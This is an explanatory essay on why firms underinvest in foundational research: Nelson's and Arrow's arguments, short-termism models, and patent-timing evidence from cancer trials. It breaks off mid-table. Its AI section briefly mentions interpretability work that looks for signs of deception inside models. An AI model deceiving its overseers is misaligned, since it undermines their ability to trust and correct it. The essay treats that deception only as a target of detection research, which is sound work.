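# Public and Corporate Funding of Foundational Research, and What It Means for AI Research Priorities

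## What foundational research is, and who pays for it

Foundational research seeks general understanding or methods on which much later work can build, whether or not anyone has a use in mind. Examples include the physics of semiconductors and the algorithms that train neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind current artificial intelligence (AI). Funders often pay for such work years before anyone can sell a result, and the profits may go to others. Governments have long paid for much of it. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow set out the standard case for this public funding in papers of 1959 and 1962, and policy writers now make the same case for AI. In *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Chris Borges and Yutong Deng argue that firms invest less in AI research than would be best for society, even when they spend heavily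 on it.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms capture too little of the value of foundational research. Rivals and strangers use the results without paying, so a firm that counts only its own returns does less of this research than would be worth doing.
2. Firms weigh distant returns too lightly. Even where a firm could capture the value, its managers discount a payoff fifteen years away more steeply than the interests of its owners or of society would justify.
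3. Public funders can fill the gap, and they do. Their money buys research that would not otherwise happen.
4. Who pays affects what researchers study, as well as how much research they do.
5. So public money should go to the important AI questions that firms leave alone.

Copying and impatience are separate problems. Firms would underinvest in research if rivals could copy the results, however patient their managers were, and managers who cared only about next year would underinvest even if patents fully protected the results. A shortfall in private research does not by itself justify public spending, because a government may fund work that firms would have done anyway, or choose projects badly. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that more research on a neglected question would benefit people. That assumption seems safe for most of science, but it needs a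 separate argument for AI, where the side effects of a discovery can include harms.

### How official statistics divide research

No statistical agency counts "foundational research". Agencies divide research and development (R&D) into three types, using definitions from OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the handbook of a club of mostly rich countries:

- **Basic research** is experimental or theoretical work that people undertake mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view".
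- **Applied research** is original investigation that also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim.
- **Experimental development** is systematic work that draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, in order to make new products or processes or improve old ones.

The manual illustrates the three categories with examples from computing. A study of the properties of general algorithms for handling large amounts of real-time data counts as basic research. A study of how spammers operate, done to reduce spam, counts as applied research. A start-up that turns researchers' code into marketing software is doing development. For hard cases, the OECD suggests asking how soon the project will give results that someone can apply and how wide the range of possible uses is.

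The manual also divides basic research into "pure" research, done without seeking economic or social benefit, and "oriented" research, done in the expectation that it will produce a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems. Foundational research includes both, as well as applied projects that have a narrow aim but yield a method of general use. Official figures for basic research are therefore a rough proxy for foundational research.

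### Bush's report and the linear model

The idea that basic research is the government's responsibility owes much to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a July 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office. President Franklin Roosevelt had asked him in November 1944 how the country should organise science in peacetime. Bush argued that new products and cures depend on a stock of basic knowledge, that the United States could no longer rely on Europe to supply it, and that industry would not supply enough of it. He concluded that the federal government should pay for basic research, chiefly in universities, and leave scientists free to choose their questions. Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950, in a form that differed from Bush's plan.

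Later readers drew from the report what economists and historians call the linear model, in which basic research comes first, applied research finds possible uses for it, development turns those uses into products, and economic growth follows. Bush did not set this out as a formal model, but the report encouraged this reading by describing basic research as the source of practical knowledge. The model appeals to policymakers because, under it, a government that pays for basic research can leave the rest to industry.

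Its main flaw is that knowledge also flows the other way, from applied work to basic research. At Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley realized that something was missing from the physics of semiconductors, and his theoretical work on the problem led to a Nobel Prize. Nelson (2006) tells this story in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*. He says that when he wrote his 1959 paper he still half believed that basic researchers work with little interest in applications, and that studying the transistor changed his mind. The OECD also warns that the order of its three categories doesn't imply a sequence, and that basic research can lead directly to a product.

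This objection weakens the linear model more than it weakens the case for public funding, since none of the premises of that case requires science to come before technology. It does weaken the idea that universities do the science and firms apply it. If hard scientific questions often arise out of practice, the first people to meet them may well work for a company.

The political scientist Donald Stokes proposed replacing the single line with two questions about any piece of research, whether the researchers are after fundamental understanding and whether they have a use in mind. Niels Bohr sought only understanding in his work on the structure of the atom, while Thomas Edison sought only practical use in his work on electric lighting. Louis Pasteur sought both, laying foundations of microbiology while working on spoilage and disease, and Stokes called that combination "Pasteur's quadrant".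 Nelson places computer science there, along with oncology and materials science. He also cites two surveys that asked industrial research executives which academic fields had contributed most to their own successes, and the executives mostly named fields of this kind.

The official categories fit AI research poorly. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained neural network is computing internally, is an example. Suppose a team finds a pattern of internal activity that tends to accompany a model's false answers. As a finding about how networks represent information, this is basic research. If the team's employer wanted to use the pattern to catch false answers in a product, the same experiment is applied research, and building the detector is development. Whoever fills in the survey form has to pick a category, and the choice may depend more on the employer than on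 the experiment. In Stokes's scheme, the work belongs in Pasteur's quadrant either way.

### Who pays, who does the work, and how soon it pays off

People who argue about "public" and "private" research often conflate who pays for it, who carries it out, and how long the results take to become useful. Nelson insists on separating the first two, and the American figures show why.

Public money often pays for work inside firms. The US Defense Department committed $56 billion to R&D by businesses in fiscal year 2024, more than half of its R&D total, according to the National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026). Most of the money in such contracts need not go to basic research, but firms do receive some federal money for it. They received about $2.6 billion in 2023, according to estimates in *U.S. basic research expenditures, by source of funds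 and performing sector*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the NSF's statistical arm. Businesses also paid for $3.3 billion of basic research in universities in 2023.

Who funds research is a poor guide to how far it is from practical use. According to the National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), development took 46% of federal R&D commitments in fiscal year 2023 and basic research took 25%, so a large part of what the federal government funds is close to use. Businesses also fund basic research, and NCSES estimates that they spent about $43 billion on it within the business sector in 2023. Bell Labs is the classic example of a private laboratory that produced fundamental physics with private funding.

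The official category also doesn't reliably predict how soon research will be used. Fusion research already had a definite use in the 1950s, generating power, but there was still no commercial plant half a century later. Software can use a result from pure mathematics within months.

Universities remain the main place where basic research is done, whoever pays for it. They carried out 11% of all American R&D in 2023 but 46% of the basic research, according to the NSF's *New report shows China science enterprise on the rise*.

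### The American figures since the 1960s

NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) estimates U.S. R&D spending at $993 billion for 2024. About two-thirds of that went to development and 15% to basic research. The shares below come from the National Science Board and NCSES; those for 1964, and those for all R&D in 2000, were calculated from the published dollar amounts.

| Share of US spending | 1964 | 2000 | 2024 |
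|---|---|---|---|
| All R&D, federal government | 67% | 25% | 19% |
| All R&D, business | 31% | 69% | 75% |
| Basic research, federal government | 71% | 58% | 40% |
| Basic research, business | 18% | 19% | 34% |

Universities, charities and state governments paid for the rest. Their share of the total was small, but they funded about a quarter of basic research in 2024.

Federal spending on basic research more than quadrupled after inflation between 1964 and 2023, from $10.4 billion to $45.8 billion in 2017 dollars. The apparent federal retreat in the table mostly reflects faster growth in business spending, especially in recent decades. *Analysis of Federal Funding for Research and Development in 2022* (Pece and Anderson, 2024) reports that business funding of basic research rose from $11 billion in 2000 to $41 billion in 2022, while federal funding rose from $33 billion to $43 billion,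 also in 2017 dollars.

Federal funding of all R&D fell from 1.86% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, according to NCSES figures. Nearly all of the decline was in applied research and development. *Washington Update*, published by FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reports federal spending on basic research of $58.8 billion in 2024. That is roughly 0.20% of GDP, compared with 0.25% in 1964.

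The figures for who funds basic research are less reliable than those for R&D as a whole. According to NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026), statisticians changed how they classified business R&D by type in 1998, and the new method counted less of it as basic research. Recorded business funding of basic research fell from $10.4 billion in 1997 to $6.6 billion in 1998. The older figures are too high by the new standard, so the table probably understates how much the business share has risen since 1964. The agency also partly models the split among non-federal funders. Companies classify their own work, so the 34% depends on how thousands of respondents interpreted "basic".

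Firms pay for a larger share of research when applied research is counted alongside basic. *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022*, from NCSES, reports that business funded 50% of the combined total in 2022. The federal government funded 34%, down from a peak of 63% in the mid-1960s. These figures may be more informative than those for basic research alone if much of what later work builds on starts out as applied research, as Nelson's account of the transistor suggests it can.

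These totals are not specific to computer science or AI. Pece and Anderson report that the Department of Health and Human Services provided 49% of federal money for basic research in fiscal year 2023. The federal 40% therefore goes largely to biology and medicine.

The series also ends before recent cuts. Federal commitments to basic research fell 4.5% in fiscal year 2025, to $45.4 billion, according to preliminary figures in NCSES's *Summary of federal obligations and outlays for research, experimental development*. The NSF, which matters more to computing than its size suggests, was doing worse. *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (June 2026), by the volunteers and researchers who track grants at Grant Witness, found that the agency's awards for the year were running far below those of earlier years, on a path similar to 1969's after adjusting for inflation and population.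 Awards could still have sped up in the last months of the fiscal year.

Americans disagree about whether such a decline would matter. The Cato Institute's *Who Should Fund Science* welcomes the shift towards corporate money and, following the work of Terence Kealey, a critic of state-funded science, expects faster growth to accompany it. Brookings' *The end of the endless frontier* (2025) expects the opposite, and credits federally funded basic science with the innovations that firms later sold. They disagree about the third premise, and spending shares cannot settle it because they do not show what research firms would have paid for without government funding.

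The large change abroad is the growth of China's R&D spending. Adjusted for differences in prices, Chinese spending on all R&D passed American spending for the first time in 2024, at $1.028 trillion against $1.009 trillion. These are estimates, and the National Science Board expects statisticians to revise them. In 2000, China spent about an eighth as much as the United States. The United States still spends a larger share of its economic output on R&D, 3.4% against China's 2.7%.

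### Capabilities research and safety research

AI research can be sorted by its aim. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply, for example through a training method that reaches the same performance with half the computing power. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent or detect serious harm from them. Interpretability researchers, for example, look for signs of deception inside a model. Either kind can be foundational, and some work serves both aims. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them better behaved and much easier to sell. Frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) do both kinds of research. Their incentives for each differ because a company can charge for a more capable model, while much of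 the benefit of preventing an accident goes to people who are not its customers.

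## Why firms capture too little of the value of foundational research

Economists use the term "appropriability" for the share of a result's value that its funder can capture. The rest goes to others as spillovers, for example to rivals who copy the result or customers who get a better product at the old price. (Spillovers can also be harms.) Nelson and Arrow expected the funder's share to be smallest for basic research.

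### Nelson's argument

Nelson's 1959 paper considers a firm that wants to develop an invention. Even if the firm is sure that customers want it, it may be right to hold off, because with existing science the work would cost more than it would earn. Albuquerque (2008) explains in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of the paper, that the firm may pay for an applied project if the missing knowledge looks cheap to obtain. But uncertainty grows as research becomes more basic, and in basic research the firm has little idea whether it will get the knowledge it needs or something quite different.

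A firm's basic research may be useful mainly to someone else. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes Nelson's remark that successful basic research often has practical value in many fields. A firm that works in only one of those fields has no easy way to profit from the others. Nelson therefore expected firms with a broad range of technologies to do more basic research, since they could probably use whatever they discovered.

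His example was Du Pont, where the chemist Wallace Carothers began studying long-chain molecules with no product in view. The company funded him because it thought almost any breakthrough in this new field would be valuable to it. The work led to nylon. According to Time's *$5 Billion Investment in Abundance*, Du Pont then spent five years and $27 million on applied research before mass production began in 1939. European scientists meanwhile used Carothers' findings to develop their own synthetic fibers, so Du Pont captured only part of the research's value, though it profited greatly.

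Akcigit and his co-authors found that French firms active in more industries between 2000 and 2006 spent a larger share of their research spending on basic research, as Nelson expected. They used this pattern to estimate that firms' decisions take no account of 68% of the spillovers from their basic research to other industries. That figure depends on their model of the economy as well as on the data, so it is better evidence that the problem is large than of its exact size.

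### Arrow's three failures

By the early 1960s, economists had shown that, under certain conditions, competition leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave three reasons why the production of knowledge does not meet those conditions.

One reason is that knowledge is indivisible. A manufacturer who wants to use a finding about lamp filaments needs the whole finding, whether the factory makes a thousand lamps or a million. Once the finding exists, letting another manufacturer use it costs almost nothing. The best use of existing knowledge is therefore to give it to everyone for the cost of passing it on, but nobody earns anything by producing knowledge at that price.

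Inappropriability makes it hard for owners to charge for information even when they want to. Without legal protection, the first buyer can reproduce the information at little cost and become a competing seller. Secrecy only partly prevents this, because a product may reveal how it was made and employees take what they know to their next job. Secrecy also keeps the information inside one firm, when other firms might have made better use of it. Patents help, but Arrow thought no law could give an owner full control over something so intangible.

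The third failure is uncertainty. Research is risky by definition, because its results can't be known in advance. In an ideal market, a firm could insure against failure and choose projects by their average return. Nobody sells such insurance, because a research team that gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. Arrow compared this with fire insurance, where a policy worth more than the building gives the owner a reason to burn it down. A large company can act as its own insurer by spreading the risk over many small projects, but he considered this an imperfect solution.

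Nelson later concluded that both early papers had made uncertainty look too orderly by assigning probabilities to possible outcomes. In many real cases, he argues, nobody had imagined the path that research eventually took, so nobody could have assigned it a probability.

### The buyer's problem

Arrow also described a difficulty on the buyer's side. Suppose a chemist offers a manufacturer a cheaper way to make batteries. The manufacturer cannot judge what the method is worth without knowing what it is, but once the chemist has explained it, the manufacturer no longer needs to pay for it.

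A patent that covers the method securely solves this problem, because the chemist can explain the method first and charge for its use afterwards. Where protection is weak, buyers have to rely on a cruder guide, such as what similar ideas have usually been worth, so an exceptionally good idea sells for too little. This strengthens the case for public funding, because a firm that discovers something useful only to other industries cannot count on selling it to them at a fair price.

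### Why basic research fares worst

Arrow gives the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. To capture the full value of that discovery, its owner would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, every researcher whom the discovery prompts to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from those researchers' discoveries. No patent office could administer such charges, and actual patent law covers much less.

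The main users of basic research are other researchers, and it is harder to charge for knowledge that goes into further research than for knowledge that goes into a product. The value of basic research is also more uncertain, so buyers are more likely to underestimate it. A firm can try to profit by keeping basic results from its competitors, but this slows down everyone else's research. Arrow thought secrecy was especially harmful early on, when researchers have little basis for choosing between approaches and society gains from trying many and sharing the results. He concluded that underinvestment "will be greater for more basic research".

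### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a project costs *C* and is worth *V* to society, and the firm that pays for it captures a fraction *a* of that value. Society gains if *V* is greater than *C*, but the firm gains only if *aV* is greater than *C*. The four hypothetical projects below each cost $10 million. All values are discounted to the present, which sets aside whether firms discount the future too heavily.

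| Invented project | Value to society (V) | Share the firm captures (a) | Firm's return (aV) | Does the firm invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement to one product | $15 million | 80% | $12 million | Yes |
| New manufacturing process | $30 million | 40% | $12 million | Yes |
| General-purpose method | $100 million | 5% | $5 million | No |
| Scientific principle | $200 million | 1% | $2 million | No |

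The firm turns down every project whose value lies between C and C divided by a. It rejects projects worth less than $25 million if it captures 40% of their value, and projects worth less than $200 million if it captures 5%. In the table, the two projects that go ahead give society a net gain of $25 million, while the two that do not would have given it a net gain of $280 million.

The most general projects drop out in this example because it assumes that a falls faster than V rises as research becomes more general. Arrow expected this pattern, but it need not hold in every field. If the general-purpose method were worth $1 billion, the firm would earn $50 million from its 5% share and would go ahead without help.

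Risk can lead firms to reject still more projects. Suppose the $12 million return on the manufacturing process is an average, with a one-in-ten chance of $120 million and otherwise nothing. A firm that could not survive losing $10 million might well refuse to fund it. Arrow thought society should accept such gambles because, over many projects, the successes pay for the failures.

### What patents recover, and what they cost

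A patent raises *a* by letting the owner charge for use. It also lowers the value society gets, because some people who would have used the result for free will not pay for it. Suppose patents cut the value of each result by a fifth.

With a patent, the firm might capture 15% of the general-purpose method's value instead of 5%. The method is now worth $80 million instead of $100 million, but the firm's share is $12 million, which is more than the $10 million cost of the research, so it invests. Society gains $70 million after costs. This is less than the $90 million it would have gained if someone had paid for the research and given the result away, but much more than if no one had done the research.

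The firm would have developed the manufacturing process anyway, however, so a patent on it brings no extra research. The patent also reduces the value of the process from $30 million to $24 million. The scientific principle would still not be worth funding for the firm, because even if a patent doubled its share to 2%, it would earn $3.2 million from a project that costs $10 million. Patents therefore help most with results between these two, where the firm's return is not far short of the cost.

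Arrow showed that some worthwhile projects would not be undertaken even if inventors could charge every user. Suppose competing manufacturers make a component for $60 and sell it at that price. An inventor who cuts the cost to $50 can charge a $10 royalty, which leaves the price unchanged and gives the inventor the entire gain. If the invention cuts the cost to $10, the inventor may earn the most from a $45 royalty, which lowers the price to $55 and increases sales. Buyers then save $5 on each component, which the inventor does not capture. Arrow tentatively suggested that this creates a bias against major inventions.

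Nelson later warned about patents on science itself, admitting that he had been wrong to assume in 1959 that nobody could patent a natural phenomenon. He describes a patent from research at Johns Hopkins University that covered an antibody that recognizes stem cells and also claimed other antibodies that do the same job. One company obtained an exclusive license. A second company was first to develop a workable process for isolating the cells, but it lost an infringement suit and in effect closed down. When the patented thing is an input to research, the losses from underuse include discoveries that competitors would have made.

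Companies do not always need exclusive rights before they will use university research. According to Nelson, industry was already widely using the Cohen-Boyer gene-splicing technique before the patent office granted the patent. He regards the license fees that the universities later collected as a tax on use.

### Why some firms pay for basic research anyway

Firms still fund basic research on a large scale. Some of this funding is consistent with the simple inequality, since a small share of a very large value can exceed the cost. Economists have also found returns to firms that aV does not include.

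The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked in a 1990 paper, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (reprinted as Rosenberg, 2009). According to a summary on AcaWiki, he pointed out that some corporate basic research happens by accident, when people working on an applied problem run into something fundamental. He also argued that established firms can wait for distant returns, and that research can show a buyer such as a government that a firm is competent.

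Rosenberg's most influential point is that doing basic research gives a firm access to other people's work. He called it "a ticket of admission to an information network". Firms need trained researchers to find the relevant published results, understand them and judge which ones matter, although economists often assume that published science is free to anyone who wants it. Good scientists will not stay at a firm that never lets them do research. A firm that does basic research may spot a useful discovery before its rivals and gain a first-mover advantage, even though they could have read the same science.

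Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal had made the related argument in 1989 that firms build their ability to understand and use outside knowledge, which they called absorptive capacity, by doing R&D themselves. This partly reverses the usual effect of spillovers. If rivals and universities produce a lot of useful knowledge, a firm has more reason to do its own research, because otherwise it cannot use what they find.

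In the worked example, this adds a second return, L, which is the value to the firm of being able to use other people's results. The firm now invests if aV plus L exceeds C. The general-purpose method returned only $5 million directly, but if working on it also let the firm gain $6 million from outside research, the project would go ahead.

The development of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, is an example. *First-mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science* (Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi, 2021) describes how Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein at the University of Texas worked out in the 1970s how the body makes cholesterol. Companies then searched for a molecule that would block one of the steps. Merck was first to isolate one that was effective in humans, partly because its scientists already knew a key chemical in the process. Merck gained from being early, but its successful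 drug also helped a competitor, Parke-Davis, which used it as a model for the more potent Lipitor.

The same economists tested the idea on patents more generally, measuring each patent's value to the firm by the stock market's response to it. Patents that cited scientific papers were worth only about 3% more than those that did not, even though later inventors cited them considerably more often. This difference in value was smaller in technical fields where many firms were patenting. Being the first to use a paper roughly halved the loss of value associated with competition, and firms that published research themselves were more likely to be first. The findings about being first support Rosenberg's argument, but the 3% difference also supports Nelson and Arrow, since it suggests that most firms earn little from knowledge their competitors can also use.

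Absorptive capacity is also a limited argument against public funding, because L is large only if somebody else is producing research worth absorbing. In the statin example, a university produced that research.

### When rivals use the results

If firms did research mainly to learn from others or to impress outsiders, a competitor's use of their papers should not bother them much. It might even help, since citations build a reputation. If they do research mainly to support their own inventions, a competitor's use of that research should make it less valuable to them.

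Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, tested how spillovers affect corporate research, using 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. They counted citations from a firm's own patents as internal use and citations from rivals' patents as spillovers. Firms produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when rivals used it.

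An earlier draft, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), covers 3,807 listed American manufacturers and reports the same pattern in share prices. A firm's stock of publications added more to its market value when its own patents drew on them, and less when rivals' patents did. *Back to Basics* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2017), a still earlier version with a different sample, reports that one citation from a firm's own patents was linked to an increase in publishing as large as the decrease linked to four outside citations.

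The 2020 draft reports these results only as associations. A promising field, for example, might lead a firm both to publish more and to cite itself more. The economists partly addressed this by comparing each firm with itself over time and by using tax credits that affected how much rivals patented. Their measure misses uses of science that never lead to a patent, and the sample excludes private companies. Still, the first premise fits the results better than the alternatives do, and firms appear to respond to how much of the value of their research they keep.

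Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center was one of the most innovative corporate laboratories of the 1970s, but Xerox failed to commercialize discoveries that benefited Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. Still, the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business, earned enough to repay the investment in the laboratory, at least for a time.

Over the whole period, citations from rivals grew faster than citations from firms' own patents. The economists suggest this may help explain why research fell as a share of corporate R&D. This is consistent with the rise in business spending on basic research after 2000, because research's share can fall while the absolute amount grows.

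### American firms between the wars

The strongest historical evidence against a simple reading of Nelson and Arrow is that American companies took up basic science in the 1920s and 1930s, when the federal government paid for very little of it. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2022) covers 466 firms that were patenting between 1926 and 1940. Two-thirds ran a research laboratory and 43% published scientific papers.

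General Electric (GE) had used trial and error to try to stop the glass of its light bulbs from blackening. Irving Langmuir, a chemist at the company, found that the tungsten filament was evaporating at high temperature, and that even a perfect vacuum would hardly lengthen the bulb's life. He proposed filling the bulb with inert gas instead. His work on this technological problem led to fundamental discoveries in surface chemistry, for which he won a Nobel Prize in 1932.

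GE could not take the science it needed from American universities, which were well behind Europe in the relevant fields and had little money for research. In 1930 Du Pont spent $5.5 million on R&D and AT&T spent $23.2 million. The two universities with the largest research budgets, Chicago and California, together spent less than Du Pont at about that time. Across the sample, firms that invested in science tended to depend on fields in which American universities were weak.

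They also tended to be large firms that dominated concentrated industries. GE had nearly 90% of American lamp sales in 1900, so it could apply any improvement to a huge output and had little reason to fear that a competitor would take the benefit. Westinghouse had 13% of the market. A 1911 antitrust settlement gave it technical information and licenses to GE's lamp patents, which further weakened its reason to do its own lamp research. In the worked example's terms, GE's a was high, and Westinghouse could get much of V without paying C.

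Arrow doubted that monopoly was good for invention. A monopolist that already earns $50 million a year and would earn $60 million with a new process gains only $10 million from inventing it. An outside inventor who licensed the same process to a competitive industry could, if the cost saving were large enough, collect the full $60 million. But Arrow acknowledged that a monopolist might capture more of an invention's value, and between the world wars this advantage seems to have mattered more than the weaker incentive. The researchers found that corporate science was associated with more novel and valuable patents and with higher market valuations, though they describe all their results as associations.

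This history shows that private funding of basic science can be substantial when firms can capture much of its value and nobody else is supplying the science. But that funding was narrow. The top 8% of the firms that published accounted for 75% of all corporate papers, and the ten largest laboratories employed half of all laboratory staff. The science followed the needs of a few companies that sold lamps, telephones or chemicals. Relying on such companies also has a drawback, because the market power that let them profit from research let them charge their customers more.

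### How far the argument goes

Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy will underinvest in research "as compared with an ideal" in which someone funds every project worth more than it costs and gives the results away. His argument gives good reason to expect private research to fall short of this ideal, and the evidence on spillovers supports it. The argument is still consistent with firms funding some basic research.

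Trajtenberg (2012), in *Can the Nelson-Arrow Paradigm Still Be the Beacon of Innovation Policy?*, accepts the argument that firms underinvest in research because they capture too little of its value, but says economists know very little about the size of the shortfall or the right total amount of R&D. One difficulty is that studies tend to measure the average return on research, while a funder needs to know the return on the next project. He also questions whether the gap between social and private returns always widens as research becomes more basic. In some areas of biotechnology both returns are high, and the private return may be enough for firms to do the work. In an obscure academic specialty both may be low, leaving little reason for anyone to fund it. He would look for fields where the social return is high and the private return is low.

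Firms may even do too much of some kinds of research. In the French study, Akcigit and his co-authors estimated that firms did too little basic research and too much applied research. Total research spending was not far below the best level, so the main problem was the mix. In their model, a subsidy paid at the same rate on all private research does little good because much of it goes to applied work, which firms already do too much of. Their preferred subsidies were 49% for basic research and 11% for applied.

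Firms' inability to capture enough of the value of research is only part of the case for universities. Nelson came to think it misleading to explain universities as a response to market failure, because what markets do badly tells us little about what universities do well. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) offers a reason that does not depend on spillovers. Universities let scientists pursue their own interests, which suits early-stage research, while firms have the advantage of focus.

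The biggest gap in the argument is that showing the market falls short doesn't show that government would do better. Arrow thought the best allocation would require funding from "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", a description that also fits a charitable foundation. But he saw two problems. Without market prices, the funder has no good way to decide how much to spend, and past rates of return are probably the best guide. The funder also needs a way to make researchers use the money well, and paying them whatever the work costs gives them little reason to economize.

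Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, gave an example in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, companies competing to supply the US Army Air Corps built prototype aircraft with their own money, and the winner of the flight tests got the production contract. Later the Air Force chose between designs on paper and covered the winner's development costs. This gave companies a reason to overpromise, and the Air Force had no competitor to turn to once it had picked a winner. Hitch accepted that development had become too expensive for companies to bear the risk alone, and he had no ready alternative.

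## Whether firms are short-sighted about research

A firm whose discoveries nobody could copy might still do too little long-term research if its managers undervalued distant returns. Suppose a company would capture the full value of two possible projects, each costing $30 million today. One pays $45 million in 3 years and the other $100 million in 18 years. The company calculates a payoff's value today by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the payoff.

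| Invented project, cost $30 million | Value today at 5% | Value today at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| $45 million in 3 years | $38.9 million | $32.0 million |
| $100 million in 18 years | $41.6 million | $13.0 million |

If the interests of the owners and of society justify a 5% discount rate, both projects are worth doing and the slow one is slightly better. A manager who uses 12% does the quick project and drops the slow one. The higher rate cuts the value of the 3-year payoff by less than a fifth, but cuts the value of the 18-year payoff by more than two-thirds.

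A high discount rate can be reasonable, because investors want higher returns from risky projects and, as Arrow pointed out, firms cannot insure themselves against failed research. Short-termism means discounting more steeply than risk and the cost of capital justify. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites two surveys that suggest managers do this. In a 1995 survey, firms demanded higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital implied, and in a 2005 survey, they gave up profitable investments to meet earnings targets. Both surveys were about investment in general, so the results may not apply to research.

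### Why managers might be impatient when investors are not

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that caring about the share price can itself make managers short-sighted, even if investors are never fooled. Many economists doubted that short-termism could last. They argued that if investors are rational, cancelling a good long-term project lowers the share price, so managers who care about the share price should be patient. Michael Jensen, a prominent advocate of this view, thought managers became short-sighted mainly when they owned too little of their company's stock.

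In his model, a company's earnings have a permanent part and a temporary part, and nobody can observe either directly. Investors therefore treat a good year as partial evidence of good years to come. The manager can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by neglecting existing customers, or raising prices and losing market share later. These moves cost the company more than they bring in, and investors cannot see them.

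Investors know that managers inflate earnings, so they mark down the reported figures by the amount they expect was added. If one manager stops, investors mark down that company's earnings anyway, and it looks worse than it is. Everyone would be better off if managers left earnings alone and investors took the figures at face value, but then each manager would gain by inflating them again. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma.

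Suppose the manager will sell a fraction s of their shares at today's price and hold the rest, and investors put a weight w on the latest earnings when they forecast future ones. In Stein's model, the manager then requires a return h from new projects, where:

1 + h = [(1 + r) / (1 − s)] × [1 + (s × w / r)]

If the manager sells nothing, h equals r, which is the right rate. In an invented example where r is 10%, the manager sells 5% of the shares, and w is 0.2, the required return rises to about 27%. If investors rely more on the latest earnings, so that w is 0.5, it rises to about 45%. Even if the manager doesn't plan to sell any shares, the required return also rises when a takeover might force a sale at the market price or when the firm needs to raise money by issuing new stock.

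Stein's model applies only to investment that outsiders can't see. Companies report their R&D spending separately, so investors can often tell a cut in research from an improvement in efficiency. But the total doesn't show whether a laboratory has replaced a ten-year project with a product upgrade. The model therefore better explains why firms might choose the wrong research than why they might do too little of it.

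One company's history partly fits the theory. In 1980 the chip maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to invest in small technology firms. Analog's income statement did not include those firms' losses until accounting rules changed in 1985. The subsidiary then cut its yearly investments from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. But Analog's in-house R&D kept growing quickly, even though its cost had always reduced reported earnings. Stein offers the case only as suggestive evidence.

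### How a patent can make a patient firm look impatient

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes another reason why even patient firms might avoid slow projects. An American patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing. Drug companies file when they discover a compound, because if they waited, a rival might file first or someone might disclose enough to make the compound unpatentable. The patent then runs while the company tests the drug, so a drug that takes 3 years to reach the market has 17 years of protection left, and one that takes 18 years has 2.

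The model divides the time the firm can earn monopoly profits by the time the product is useful, discounting later years in both. If the firm and society have the same annual discount rate, r, and the product never becomes obsolete, this ratio is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^(20 − L), where L is the commercialization lag, the time between an invention and its first sale as a product. The table uses a social discount rate of 5%.

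| Share of the product's discounted useful life in which the firm earns monopoly profits | 3-year lag | 18-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Patient firm, discounting at 5% | 56% | 9% |
| Impatient firm, discounting at 12% | 31% | 3% |

The patient firm turns down the 18-year project because it would capture too little of the value, though an outsider might well call the decision short-sighted. This is Nelson and Arrow's problem, and it gets worse the longer a project takes, because the firm gets fewer protected years. Impatience adds to the effect, because an impatient firm also gives each of those years too little weight.

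The calculation leaves out a partial remedy in American law, which since 1984 has given qualifying drug companies back half a year of patent life for each year a drug spends in clinical trials, up to five years. In the model of Budish and his co-authors, the best policy would go further and give inventions that take longer to develop more protected years on the market than quicker ones.

### Evidence from cancer trials

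Firms leave few records of the research they decided against, so it is hard to tell why a drug does not exist. The wait for profits may have been too long, but demand may also have been weak or scientific leads lacking. Budish and colleagues studied cancer because the wait is predictable. Regulators usually require evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes longer to collect when patients already survive for many years.

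They give the example of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company funded one, which tested a treatment for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. The researchers followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and found that the treatment added 3.9 months of life. That trial took 3 years. The National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, funded the other, which tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. That trial followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years in all.

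To see whether this pattern was general, the economists matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records. Some trials accepted patients at several stages, so the counts below overlap.

| Type of trial | Approximate five-year survival | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent cancer | Poor (not recorded) | 17,679 |
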